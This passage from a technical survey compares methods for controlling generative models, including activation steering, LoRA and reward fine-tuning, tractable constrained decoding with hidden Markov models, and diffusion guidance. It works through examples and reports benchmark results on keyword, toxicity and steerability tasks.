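u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ (r(0) + … + r(k − 1)) + K_d (r(k) − r(k − 1))

If the error in one dimension is 4, 3 and 2 at three successive layers, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the steering at the third layer is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65. Proportional steering alone would give 2.

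Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the constants and the layers' amplification of errors stay within certain bounds, the integral term cancels the part of a lasting disturbance that steering can influence, but not the rest. The theorem concerns the average gap between two sets of prompts, so a single reply can be far from the target even when that gap is zero. Like the guarantee for LiSeCo, the theorem does not cover the meaning of the output.

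How much feedback PID Steering uses is also debatable. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that it computes its vectors in advance and so does not respond to the reply it is steering. Their own method measures how strongly the wanted feature is present at each layer during generation and scales the correction to the shortfall. It also approximates each layer as a linear function to predict how later layers will transform the correction. Their worst-case bounds again describe how close the activations come to a set value.

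### Changing the weights

Steering makes one of the changes that fine-tuning can make. Part of a network's computation multiplies the activations h by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b, called the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector to the result is the same as changing b. Fine-tuning can also change W, and the effect of that change depends on h, so it can differ between inputs.

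Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that steering can reproduce much of what fine-tuning does when the changes are small and the added vector is a trained function of the activations. Some differences remain. A transformer block adds the result of its computation to its input. Fine-tuning the weights can change that result without changing the input, while steering after the addition changes the sum.

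In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the wanted output and adjust the weights to make those examples more probable. They do this by minimising the sum of −log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over the tokens of each example. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, so improbable tokens have the most influence on training.

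Developers often freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 32, the thin matrices hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent of the large matrix's 16.8 million. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) used adapters of this rank to give models emotions and personality traits, and controlled their strength by varying the number of training steps. With a steering vector, a user can adjust the strength by changing one number.

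Ordinary supervised fine-tuning fixes one style of behaviour. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, wanted users to choose the style afterwards, and trained a model on labelled answers in four steps:

1. They trained a model to rate answers on seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, each from 0 to 9. The training data came from a public set of conversations that people had already rated.
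2. They used this model to rate the answers in their training data, including answers from a collection that had no such ratings.
3. They fine-tuned a language model to produce each answer given the prompt and a list of its ratings, such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9".
4. They asked the fine-tuned model for answers of the highest quality, rated what it produced, and trained it again on those answers with the ratings they had actually received.

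Poor answers are useful in this scheme because the model learns them together with their low ratings. A user who wants a funnier reply asks for a higher humour score. The method closely resembles the control codes of CTRL, except that it adds the labels after pretraining. Castillo and colleagues therefore include a fine-tuned model of this type among their baselines.

The third step teaches the model which answers tend to accompany which ratings, but it doesn't penalise answers that miss the requested rating. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a later version that samples several answers and trains the model towards p(answer | ratings, prompt), calculated using the rating model. This is the same target as in the restaurant example, but here it is used for fine-tuning.

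### A target shared by guidance and reward training

In another common form of fine-tuning, people choose the better of two answers, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then raises the average reward of the language model's outputs. Reward alone is a poor goal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best way to maximize it would be to produce only the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward measured people's preferences perfectly.

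Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original distribution and p the new one, they maximise

J(p) = average of r(x) under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

where r(x) is the reward for output x and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL(p, p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x) / p₀(x)) under p. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

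We can find the best p exactly. Define a candidate distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(p*(x) / p₀(x)) + β log Z

Putting this into J(p) makes the terms with p₀ cancel, which leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

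Suppose there are only two possible outputs. The first has a prior probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, the second has a prior of 0.8 and a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The first output's weight becomes 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48, and the second's stays at 0.8. After rescaling, the first has a probability of about 0.65. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Probability of the rewarded output | Average reward | Penalty | J |
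|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 (optimum) | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 (always) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Always choosing the rewarded output earns so large a penalty that it is no better than leaving the model alone.

Guidance and fine-tuning can have exactly the same target distribution. This happens when the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, log p(a | x), because exp(r(x)/β) is then p(a | x) raised to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the optimum is p₀(x) × p(a | x) / Z, which FUDGE approximates token by token. When β is 1/3, it is the distribution in which "wonderful" rose to 63 per cent of the restaurant reviews.

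The formula also explains direct preference optimisation, which Dong and colleagues list as an attempt to simplify reward training. For two answers to the same prompt, the unknown Z cancels, so the difference in reward is β times the difference in log(p*(x) / p₀(x)). In the two-output example, this is 0.5 × (1.18 + 0.82) = 1, which matches the original reward difference. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to people's choices without training a separate reward model.

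Some goals concern a whole collection of outputs. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) give the example of a model that should write only about sport and mention a female character in half of its texts. No single text can satisfy or violate the second requirement. Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution closest to the original model among all those that meet the requirements, and it again has the form of p₀(x) times an exponential. If 20 per cent of the model's sports texts mention a female character, those texts need four times their original weight to match the other 80 per cent, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The required average determines the weight here, whereas in reward training the developer sets β by hand. Khalifa and colleagues then train a language model to approximate this distribution, because the formula can only be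 used to compare texts, not to generate them.

### Aiming at the target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways for control to fail. The target may be wrong, for instance because the reward model rates bad answers highly, or the method may not come close to the target. A wrong target affects every method that uses it, but methods differ in how close they come to it.

The methods also need extra computation at different times. DExperts needs it for every token generated, but a user can change its strength immediately. A model fine-tuned on a reward runs as fast as the original or nearly as fast, but changing β requires another training run.

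Neither FUDGE nor reward training is certain to reach p*. FUDGE depends on a classifier's predictions about unfinished text. Reward training reaches the optimum only if it converges and the network can represent the distribution, and developers usually stop it early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. This argument does not apply to activation steering, because a difference of averages does not specify how probable any output should be.

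Rare outputs make both problems worse. Suppose the desired output has a prior probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and nearly everything else has a reward of 0. With β at 0.5, its probability rises only to about 7 in a million. To make it appear half the time, a developer has to lower β to about 0.07. At that setting, any output that the reward model overrates by 0.5 becomes roughly a thousand times too likely relative to the others.

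## Does generating one token at a time rule out exact control?

FUDGE uses a classifier to estimate the probability that an unfinished text will end up with the wanted property. An exact calculation adds up all the ways in which the text could continue:

p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σ p(continuation | x₁, …, xₜ) × p(a | whole text)

If the text must end with "in the park", the last factor is 1 for texts that do and 0 for the rest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens still to write, the sum has about 10⁴⁷ terms.

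An autoregressive model quickly gives the probability of any single continuation, but it offers no generally fast way to compute the sum over all continuations that meet a requirement. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1996 result by Roth for the claim that conditioning on such a requirement is often intractable, even when the requirement is just a keyword at the end of a sentence. *TRACE Back from the Future* cites the same result and adds that such sums are often hard even to approximate. On standard assumptions, this worst-case result means that no efficient method works for every autoregressive model, but the sum may be easy to compute for a particular one.

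Generating one token at a time does not rule out exact control. The target p(x | a) is a distribution over texts, so it is a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on a as well as on the preceding tokens. A system that had these probabilities could sample exactly from the target while writing from left to right, but they are hard to compute.

### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The required second token follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Each acceptable text then has a probability of 0.09, so exact control should produce a text beginning with A half the time.

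| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Share that begins with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 50% |
| Blocking wrong endings at the last step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| A predictor that overrates A's chance as 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 67% |

If the system with the faulty predictor also blocks wrong endings at the last step, all three methods produce the required ending every time. A test that checked only the ending would give all three a perfect score, although two of them produce the wrong mixture of texts.

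Generating whole texts and discarding the failures also gives exactly 50 per cent. Only 18 per cent of texts pass, so each accepted text takes between five and six attempts on average. Exact control of an autoregressive model is therefore already possible, but it takes far too many attempts when the required ending is rare.

Many tools for structured output use blocking. At each step they remove the tokens that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, and they leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, call this "myopic" because it favours texts that are likely at each step over texts that are likely as a whole. An example in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect. Given a sentence that had to end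 with "in the park", a blocking tool produced a garbled fragment about a silhouette and added the phrase after a full stop. The paper's own system, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Weighting the texts afterwards can correct this distortion. Each text that blocking produces gets a weight equal to the probability of the ending it was forced to take, which is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. On average, nine of every ten texts begin with A and one begins with B, so the two groups have equal total weight, and drawing texts in proportion to their weights restores the 50 per cent. But about 35 per cent of batches of ten contain no text that begins with B, and weighting cannot restore the 50 per cent in those batches.

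Ahmed and colleagues therefore look for better candidates. They draw a sentence from the model and build a simplified distribution around it, in which the probability of each new token depends on the original sentence and not on the other new tokens. They can condition this distribution exactly on the constraint and draw candidates from it. Then they weight each candidate by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the simplified distribution. Every output satisfies the constraint, but the distribution of outputs only approximates the target.

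### Doing the sum in a simpler model

GeLaTo, built by Zhang, Dang and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and computes the sum over continuations with a hidden Markov model trained to approximate it. At each position, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The state determines the probabilities of the token at that position and of the next state. Earlier text can influence later text only through the current state, so the sum needs one entry per state and position instead of one term per continuation.

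To take a case with invented numbers, suppose there are two hidden states, "outdoor" and "indoor", and the model stays in the same state from one token to the next with probability 0.9. The last token has to be "park", which has probability 0.5 in the outdoor state and 0 in the indoor state. Let gₜ(z) be the chance of success from state z at position t. We can fill in a table from the end backwards with

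gₜ(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) × gₜ₊₁(z′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states z′.

| Position | Outdoor | Indoor |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One before the last | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.00 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.00 = 0.05 |
| Two before the last | 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.41 | 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09 |

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a large amount of text from the language model and train the hidden Markov model on it.
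2. For a given constraint, fill in the table from the last position back to the first.
3. During generation, calculate how probable each hidden state would be after each candidate token, and average the table's entries with these probabilities as weights.
4. Multiply the language model's probability for each candidate by this average, rescale, and sample.

If choosing "walking" two positions before the end makes the outdoor state 90 per cent probable, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.38. If "typing" makes the outdoor state only 10 per cent probable, the chance is about 0.12. The system therefore raises the probability of "walking" about threefold relative to that of "typing", two tokens before the phrase is due.

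GeLaTo handled one kind of constraint, a set of keywords that must appear. Ctrl-G accepts any constraint that can be checked by a deterministic finite automaton, which reads tokens one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. To check that a text contains "gets cold", the automaton needs three states: nothing relevant so far, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. The table then has an entry for every pair of hidden state and automaton state at each position. For n tokens, m transitions in the automaton and h hidden states, the running time is proportional to n × m × h². Users can combine automata with "and", "or" and "not", and a new constraint needs no new training, whereas FUDGE needs a new classifier.

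The constraint is guaranteed to hold because the table gives a token zero chance of success when no continuation after it can satisfy the constraint, and the system never picks such a token. The mixture of texts isn't guaranteed to be right, however, because the hidden Markov model only approximates the language model. In the two-token example, the faulty predictor likewise always produces a correct ending but gets the share of A wrong.

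### How good does the imitation have to be?

In the GeLaTo experiments, the sentences improved as the hidden Markov model came to fit the language model better. But the number of hidden states limits how close the fit can be. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a hidden Markov model with h hidden states can carry at most log₂ h bits of information from the text so far to its continuation, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 states GeLaTo used.

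A standard hidden Markov model also captures context poorly. After "they fired the coach after just one", words such as "season" and "game" should be more likely than if "coach" were replaced with "employee", but Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that this swap barely changed the standard model's predictions. Their system, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), estimates the hidden state from the language model's own activations, which summarise the context far better. The hidden Markov model then does the calculation as before. Because the language model has already computed those activations, generation takes only 14 per cent longer than without control.

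The common test for these systems is CommonGen, in which a model must write a natural sentence that uses three to five given words in any grammatical form. BLEU-4 measures how much the wording overlaps with sentences that people wrote for the same words. All the systems below control GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. The GeLaTo and LTLA papers fine-tuned it on CommonGen sentences before applying control. A*esque searches for good sentences using a rough estimate of how they will continue.

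| System | Sentences that meet the constraint | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| A*esque | 98.8% | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 31.5 |
| LTLA | 100% | 32.1 |

The methods' design guarantees the scores of 100 per cent, so the BLEU-4 column is more informative. BLEU-4 is higher for the newer systems, although LTLA's lead over Ctrl-G's published score is small enough that differences in training might explain it. Including the keywords in the fine-tuning also raises BLEU-4, which reached 34.1 when Zhang, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences preceded by their keywords and combined it with the same kind of lookahead.

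Zhang, Kung and colleagues also applied Ctrl-G to a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that had to insert text into stories under combined requirements for length and key phrases. Human judges counted an insertion as satisfactory if it was fluent and met every requirement, and the satisfaction rate was over 30 per cent higher than for GPT-4. This shows that a calculation during generation can make up for a large difference in model size. The result is weak evidence of how often current models fail such tasks, because they are much stronger than GPT-4.

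Nested structures need more than a finite automaton. A program that checks brackets has to track which ones are still open, and with two types of bracket, d open brackets can form 2ᵈ sequences, or about a million at a depth of 20. PASTA-G, the method in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026), avoids listing these sequences by splitting the problem into closing the innermost open bracket within some number of tokens and closing the others in the tokens that remain. It stores the chance of closing each type of bracket in each number of tokens, then combines these chances as needed. For a class of grammars that covers languages such as JSON and SQL, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with length.

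So far PASTA-G consists of a proof and a small demonstration. Scribner and colleagues found that its probabilities were identical to brute-force sums for strings of up to ten tokens, using randomly generated hidden Markov models with two states. They did not test the quality of text from a language model. Their speed test, in which Ctrl-G's running time grew exponentially, also used only one type of bracket. With one type, an automaton only has to count the open brackets, so a smaller automaton would have avoided that growth. A remaining practical difficulty is that a language model's tokens often straddle the grammar's symbols, for instance by joining a space to the following word.

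### Models that can fill any position

Energy-based models drop the left-to-right order. They give each complete text x a number E(x), its energy, and define

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

so that texts with low energy are more probable. A developer adds a requirement by adding a term to the energy. Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all texts, which is as hard to compute as the sums above, but a sampler that revises one text repeatedly can do without it.

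*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) is an early system of this kind. It masks a random position, and BERT, a model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, proposes a replacement. The system accepts or rejects it according to how the energy changes. Z cancels in this comparison because it is the same for both versions of the text. The sampler makes 8 to 15 passes over every position, and *TRACE* lists its running time as 7.5 times that of ordinary generation. Mix and Match combines already trained models without training them further, so it adds control afterwards, even though it does not generate from left to right.

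A diffusion language model that fills in masked positions can handle the two-token example more directly. We put the required ending in the second position and let the model fill the first. If it has learned the distribution well, it chooses A with probability 0.5, without computing a sum during generation. This is an advantage when the requirement fixes particular tokens in particular places. A requirement to mention a park somewhere still means accounting for all the places and wordings that would satisfy it. An autoregressive model can also learn to do this if its training data put the ending first, much as Zhang, Dang and colleagues put the keywords before each sentence. Part of the diffusion model's advantage therefore comes from its training objective, which is to predict missing tokens from whichever tokens are visible.

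Diffusion-LM, a model from 2022, refined a whole text as a set of continuous vectors and used gradients from a classifier to steer it. In more recent work the control signal is often an ordinary prompt, strengthened by classifier-free guidance. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, studied this in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. If ℓ₀ is a token's log-probability without the prompt and ℓ₁ its log-probability with it, the guided score is

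ℓ₀ + (1 + γ)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

At γ = 0 the model follows the prompt. If the prompt makes a token twice as probable, γ = 1 makes it four times as probable before rescaling. Developers usually keep γ constant. Zhou and Van de Cruys instead trained a small network by reinforcement learning to choose γ at each stage of generation, and left LLaDA unchanged.

| Task | Success with the best constant γ | Success with a learned schedule |
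|---|---|---|
| Write a sentence with ten given keywords | 71.4% | 74.6% |
| Shorten a sentence to 40–80% of its length | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Turn a positive sentence negative | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Turn a negative sentence positive | 32.8% | 40.2% |

For keywords and length, the best schedule was strongest in the early and middle stages, when the model determines the sentence's structure. For sentiment, it started strong and then weakened.

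The gains are considerable for length, but being able to fill any position does not make control exact. LLaDA was also not completely free to choose positions here, because it filled the text one block at a time, in order. Zhou and Van de Cruys acknowledge that diffusion language models still perform worse than autoregressive ones, and they ran no autoregressive model on these tasks. Their results therefore show that the timing of guidance matters within one architecture, but they do not show which architecture is easier to control.

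### Conditioning is hard for diffusion models too

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that changing the architecture cannot remove the difficulty in general. They study diffusion models of continuous data such as images, where the task is to sample an image given a partial or noisy measurement of it. Examples include filling in a damaged photograph and reconstructing a medical scan.

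The proof uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying large primes is probably an example. Suppose each data point consists of two such primes followed by their product. It is easy to generate a data point by choosing two primes and multiplying them. But generating one with a given product requires factoring that product, which is presumed to be hard, and much of today's encryption relies on that difficulty.

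On the same data, an autoregressive model that generates the primes first fails when it has to end with a given product. If it generates the product first, it has to factor the product to continue. A masked model cannot learn to fill in the primes either, because a network of practical size that did so would have solved the factoring problem.

Gupta and colleagues begin with a simple construction of this kind, which pairs a random string s with f(s), the output of a one-way function. A diffusion model might be unable to represent these data efficiently, and then the example would prove nothing about conditioning. They therefore encode f(s) in tiny offsets that disappear when noise is added. They then show that a network of moderate size is enough for a diffusion model to do fast unconditional sampling. If one-way functions exist, conditional sampling from some such models still takes longer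 than any polynomial in the size of the data. If some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse, generating samples and discarding those that don't meet the condition is close to the best general method.

This is again a worst-case result, and it relies on cryptography that ordinary photographs and sentences don't involve. Gupta and colleagues note that existing approximations give promising results in practice, although all of them fail on some inputs. LeCun's critics and supporters could both accept that conditioning can be intractable, but the theorem implies that left-to-right generation alone cannot be the cause, since a model that refines everything at once runs into the same problem.

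### Tone and topic

A program can check the constraints discussed so far. For tone, a system usually relies on a neural network that scores the whole text, and such a network has no simple structure that the backward calculation could use. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, call this kind of control "doubly hard" for that reason. They give the example "He's got some attitude!", which sounds snarky although no single token in it does.

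TRACE makes the sum possible by using a much simpler classifier. Each token in the vocabulary has a weight between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text is acceptable is the product of its tokens' weights. A text with two tokens of weight 0.8 and the rest of weight 1 has a probability of 0.64. The backward table can include these weights, so the calculation is exact for this classifier and this hidden Markov model, but not for the language model or for toxicity as readers would judge it.

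This crude classifier nevertheless worked well. In a standard test, GPT-2 Large without control produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 25 per cent of prompts. DExperts reduced the figure to 13 per cent and TRACE to between 2 and 3 per cent, or below 2 per cent with a stronger setting. TRACE took about 1.1 times as long to generate text as the model without control, while DExperts took two to three times as long. Some rival methods had classifiers that judged finished texts more accurately than TRACE's, so TRACE's better handling of possible continuations seems to have outweighed its less accurate classifier.

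Other results suggest that the sum over continuations matters less for tone than this comparison implies. Direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that does not calculate this sum, also lowered toxicity to between 2 and 3 per cent, though its texts were less varied. LTLA's more accurate lookahead, which had helped with keywords, lowered toxicity only from 1.6 to 1.5 per cent.

Experiments by Ahmed, Belem and colleagues suggest when lookahead is worth using. Their method, SConE, drafts a continuation for each candidate token and approximates the classifier's score for all similar continuations at once. They compared it with best-of-N sampling on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, generating ten texts for each of 400 prompts.

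| Goal | No control | Best-of-N | SConE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text: prompts with at least one toxic result | 37.25% | 2.75% | 0.25% |
| Produce toxic text: prompts with at least one toxic result | 37.25% | 62.50% | 93.75% |
| Produce toxic text from harmless prompts only | 10.00% | 37.00% | 88.00% |

Most texts from this model are harmless, so choosing among a few finished drafts (best-of-N) removes nearly all the toxicity, and lookahead adds little. Lookahead helps more when the target is rare. It more than doubles the success rate when the goal is a toxic reply to a harmless prompt. SConE uses the same classifier to steer and to measure success, which may inflate its score, but best-of-N has the same advantage.

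How rare the acceptable texts are therefore seems to matter more than whether a requirement concerns wording or tone. The intractable sum does the most harm when exact wording is required, because the required texts are usually a tiny share of what the model would write and a near miss counts as a failure. In those cases the evidence fits the prediction that a better calculation brings better results, and none of the hidden Markov systems has to retrain the language model when the constraint changes. When the requirement is a friendly tone or a given topic, a large share of likely texts is acceptable, and an approximate method can usually find one. Control then depends on how well the classifier captures the quality people want.

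The exact sum also adds little resistance to attack. Simple blocking with an automaton is enough to keep a banned password out of the output under every prompt, including a hostile one. Neither blocking nor the exact sum stops the model from spelling the password backwards, unless that spelling is banned too.

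## How well does added control work on today's models?

Exact calculation helps with requirements that a program can check, but users still depend on prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning to control tone, personality or the look of a picture. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well these methods work. Most of the models tested were open and had fewer than 15 billion parameters, partly because researchers cannot steer the activations of a model whose weights are secret. The strongest current models would probably score higher, at least with prompts.

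### How much of the range a prompt can reach

Cheng and colleagues examined whether prompts can bring a model to every value of a property, however the conversation begins. Formality, for example, can take any value between 0 and 1, so they accept a result within a margin of 0.1, which divides the scale into ten intervals. The tester sends many prompts and records which intervals the outputs fall into.

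An interval that each prompt hits with probability p escapes m prompts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With N intervals, the chance of missing at least one is at most N times that. To keep it below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

prompts, and never fewer than N. With N at 10 and both δ and p at 0.05, the formula gives the 104 inputs mentioned earlier. The tester then repeats the procedure from many random openings and keeps only the intervals that turned up every time. An interval that just 90 per cent of openings can reach passes 57 such checks with a probability of about 0.0025. These bounds hold for any generative model because they use nothing but its inputs and outputs.

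For the formality test, the researchers asked three small models for a story with a given formality score, and a separate neural network scored the result. An automatic reply told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores. The exchange lasted up to five turns. Without examples in the request, no model covered the whole scale from at least 90 per cent of openings, and all three leaned towards formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every level by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

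Calibration also varied. With five examples, Qwen3-4B was the most accurate of the three models, with a typical error of 0.09. The feedback often made the models overshoot, even though it showed how far off they were. Five examples in a single turn helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five turns of feedback did, but SmolLM3-3B benefited more from the feedback.

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, giving none of them examples. The larger models covered more of the formality scale, and accuracy improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. But even the 14-billion model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. This is modestly better than chance, since two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average, but a model that wrote every story at a formality of 0.5 would also miss by 0.25. The correlation between requested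 and measured formality rose with size, so the larger models did respond to the request, though inaccurately.

The results also depend heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B matched formality poorly but was almost perfect when asked for an odd or even number or for a string of a set length. For images, the researchers requested between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects, compared with about 7 for a random count. The number it drew rose with the number requested (correlation above 0.9), so its errors were mostly in the amount rather than the direction. Placing an object in a given corner or in the centre worked less well than counting, and prompts could not control colour saturation.

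### What users get from the same model

Cheng and colleagues sent prompts from fixed templates. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested whether people can find a prompt that works. They split a user's disappointment into two parts:

best possible score − score the user gets = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − score the user gets)

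They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. Suppose a user would score the ideal picture 10, the best picture the model can make 8, and the picture they end up with 5. The producibility gap is then 2 and the steerability gap is 3. A model with a wider range of outputs could close the first gap and leave the second unchanged.

Researchers usually don't know the best picture a model can make for a given user, so Vafa and colleagues sampled a picture from the model itself and asked a participant to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model has already produced the goal picture, the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall is a failure of steering. They tested ten text-to-image models with 554 goal pictures, allowed five attempts at each, and had other participants judge the results.

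The judges found 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10 per cent. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Much of this progress was luck. A language model randomly rewrote the participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any results. Its best picture achieved 52 per cent of the participants' improvement when it had as many attempts as they did, and 87 per cent when it had 20.

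Poor descriptions explain only part of the problem, because the model often failed to follow reasonable ones. In 54 per cent of cases, judges thought the participant's first prompt described the goal better than it described the picture the model made from it. Letting participants choose the random seed, the number that sets the starting noise, made no significant difference.

A smaller study tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants tried to get the model to turn a news headline into a particular rewritten version, and judges were very satisfied with 17 per cent of the results. But participants could not use any word that appeared only in the target headline, which made the task harder than most real requests.

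Vafa and colleagues then changed the interface but kept the model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. After a first text prompt, the system showed two variations of the picture, and the participant picked one or kept the current picture. The system made the variations by adding random changes to the noise and to the numerical form of the prompt. One version used reinforcement learning to set the size of these changes, based on the round and on whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. The researchers trained it with a simulated user who always picked the picture closest to the goal. They tested all versions on 500 people, with pictures made from ordinary captions and with abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words.

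| Interface | Gain in similarity, captions | Last picture better than first | Gain in similarity, tiles | Last picture better than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among variations of a learned size | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The learned version more than doubled the gain from rewriting prompts, but that gain was small to begin with, so this does not solve the steering problem. Still, the generator was the same in all three rows, so at least part of the steerability gap came from how people had to express what they wanted.

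Developers can also easily raise a model's steerability in a useless way, by limiting the pictures it can produce. A model that always returned the same picture would be perfectly steerable by Vafa and colleagues' measure. When they restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 to a few random seeds, which reduced the number of pictures it could produce, people came closer to their goals.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors compared

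Researchers who build steering methods long tested them on their own choice of behaviours. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a common benchmark. In the version most later papers use, each method has to make Gemma 2, an open model from Google, bring a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. There are 500 concepts for each model size. A language model judges every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept is present (c), whether the answer addresses the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

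3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore cannot win by repeating the concept at the expense of the answer.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list these scores for steering at layer 20:

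| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.71 | not listed |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Prompting scores highest, with fine-tuning slightly lower on the smaller model. Difference of means, which needs no training, scores far lower. Prompting's score also rises the most in absolute terms with the larger model, while LoRA's does not rise. All the methods score well below the maximum of 2.

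The poor result for sparse autoencoders in the last row is surprising. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from descriptions of such features, which should have favoured this method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, the method came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, which suggests that the poor result was partly due to wrong labels. But prompting still comes first, because LoRA is itself well behind it on the 9-billion-parameter model.

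### Broad traits and exact wording

A single average can hide large differences between targets, so *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets each target at three levels of detail. For example, the model should sound enthusiastic at the broadest level, use celebratory emphasis at the next, and include the word "hooray" at the most detailed. The benchmark has eight targets at each level for personality, sentiment and features of language. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 4 on the target, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean.

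These are the overall scores for personality on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. RePS is a steering vector trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
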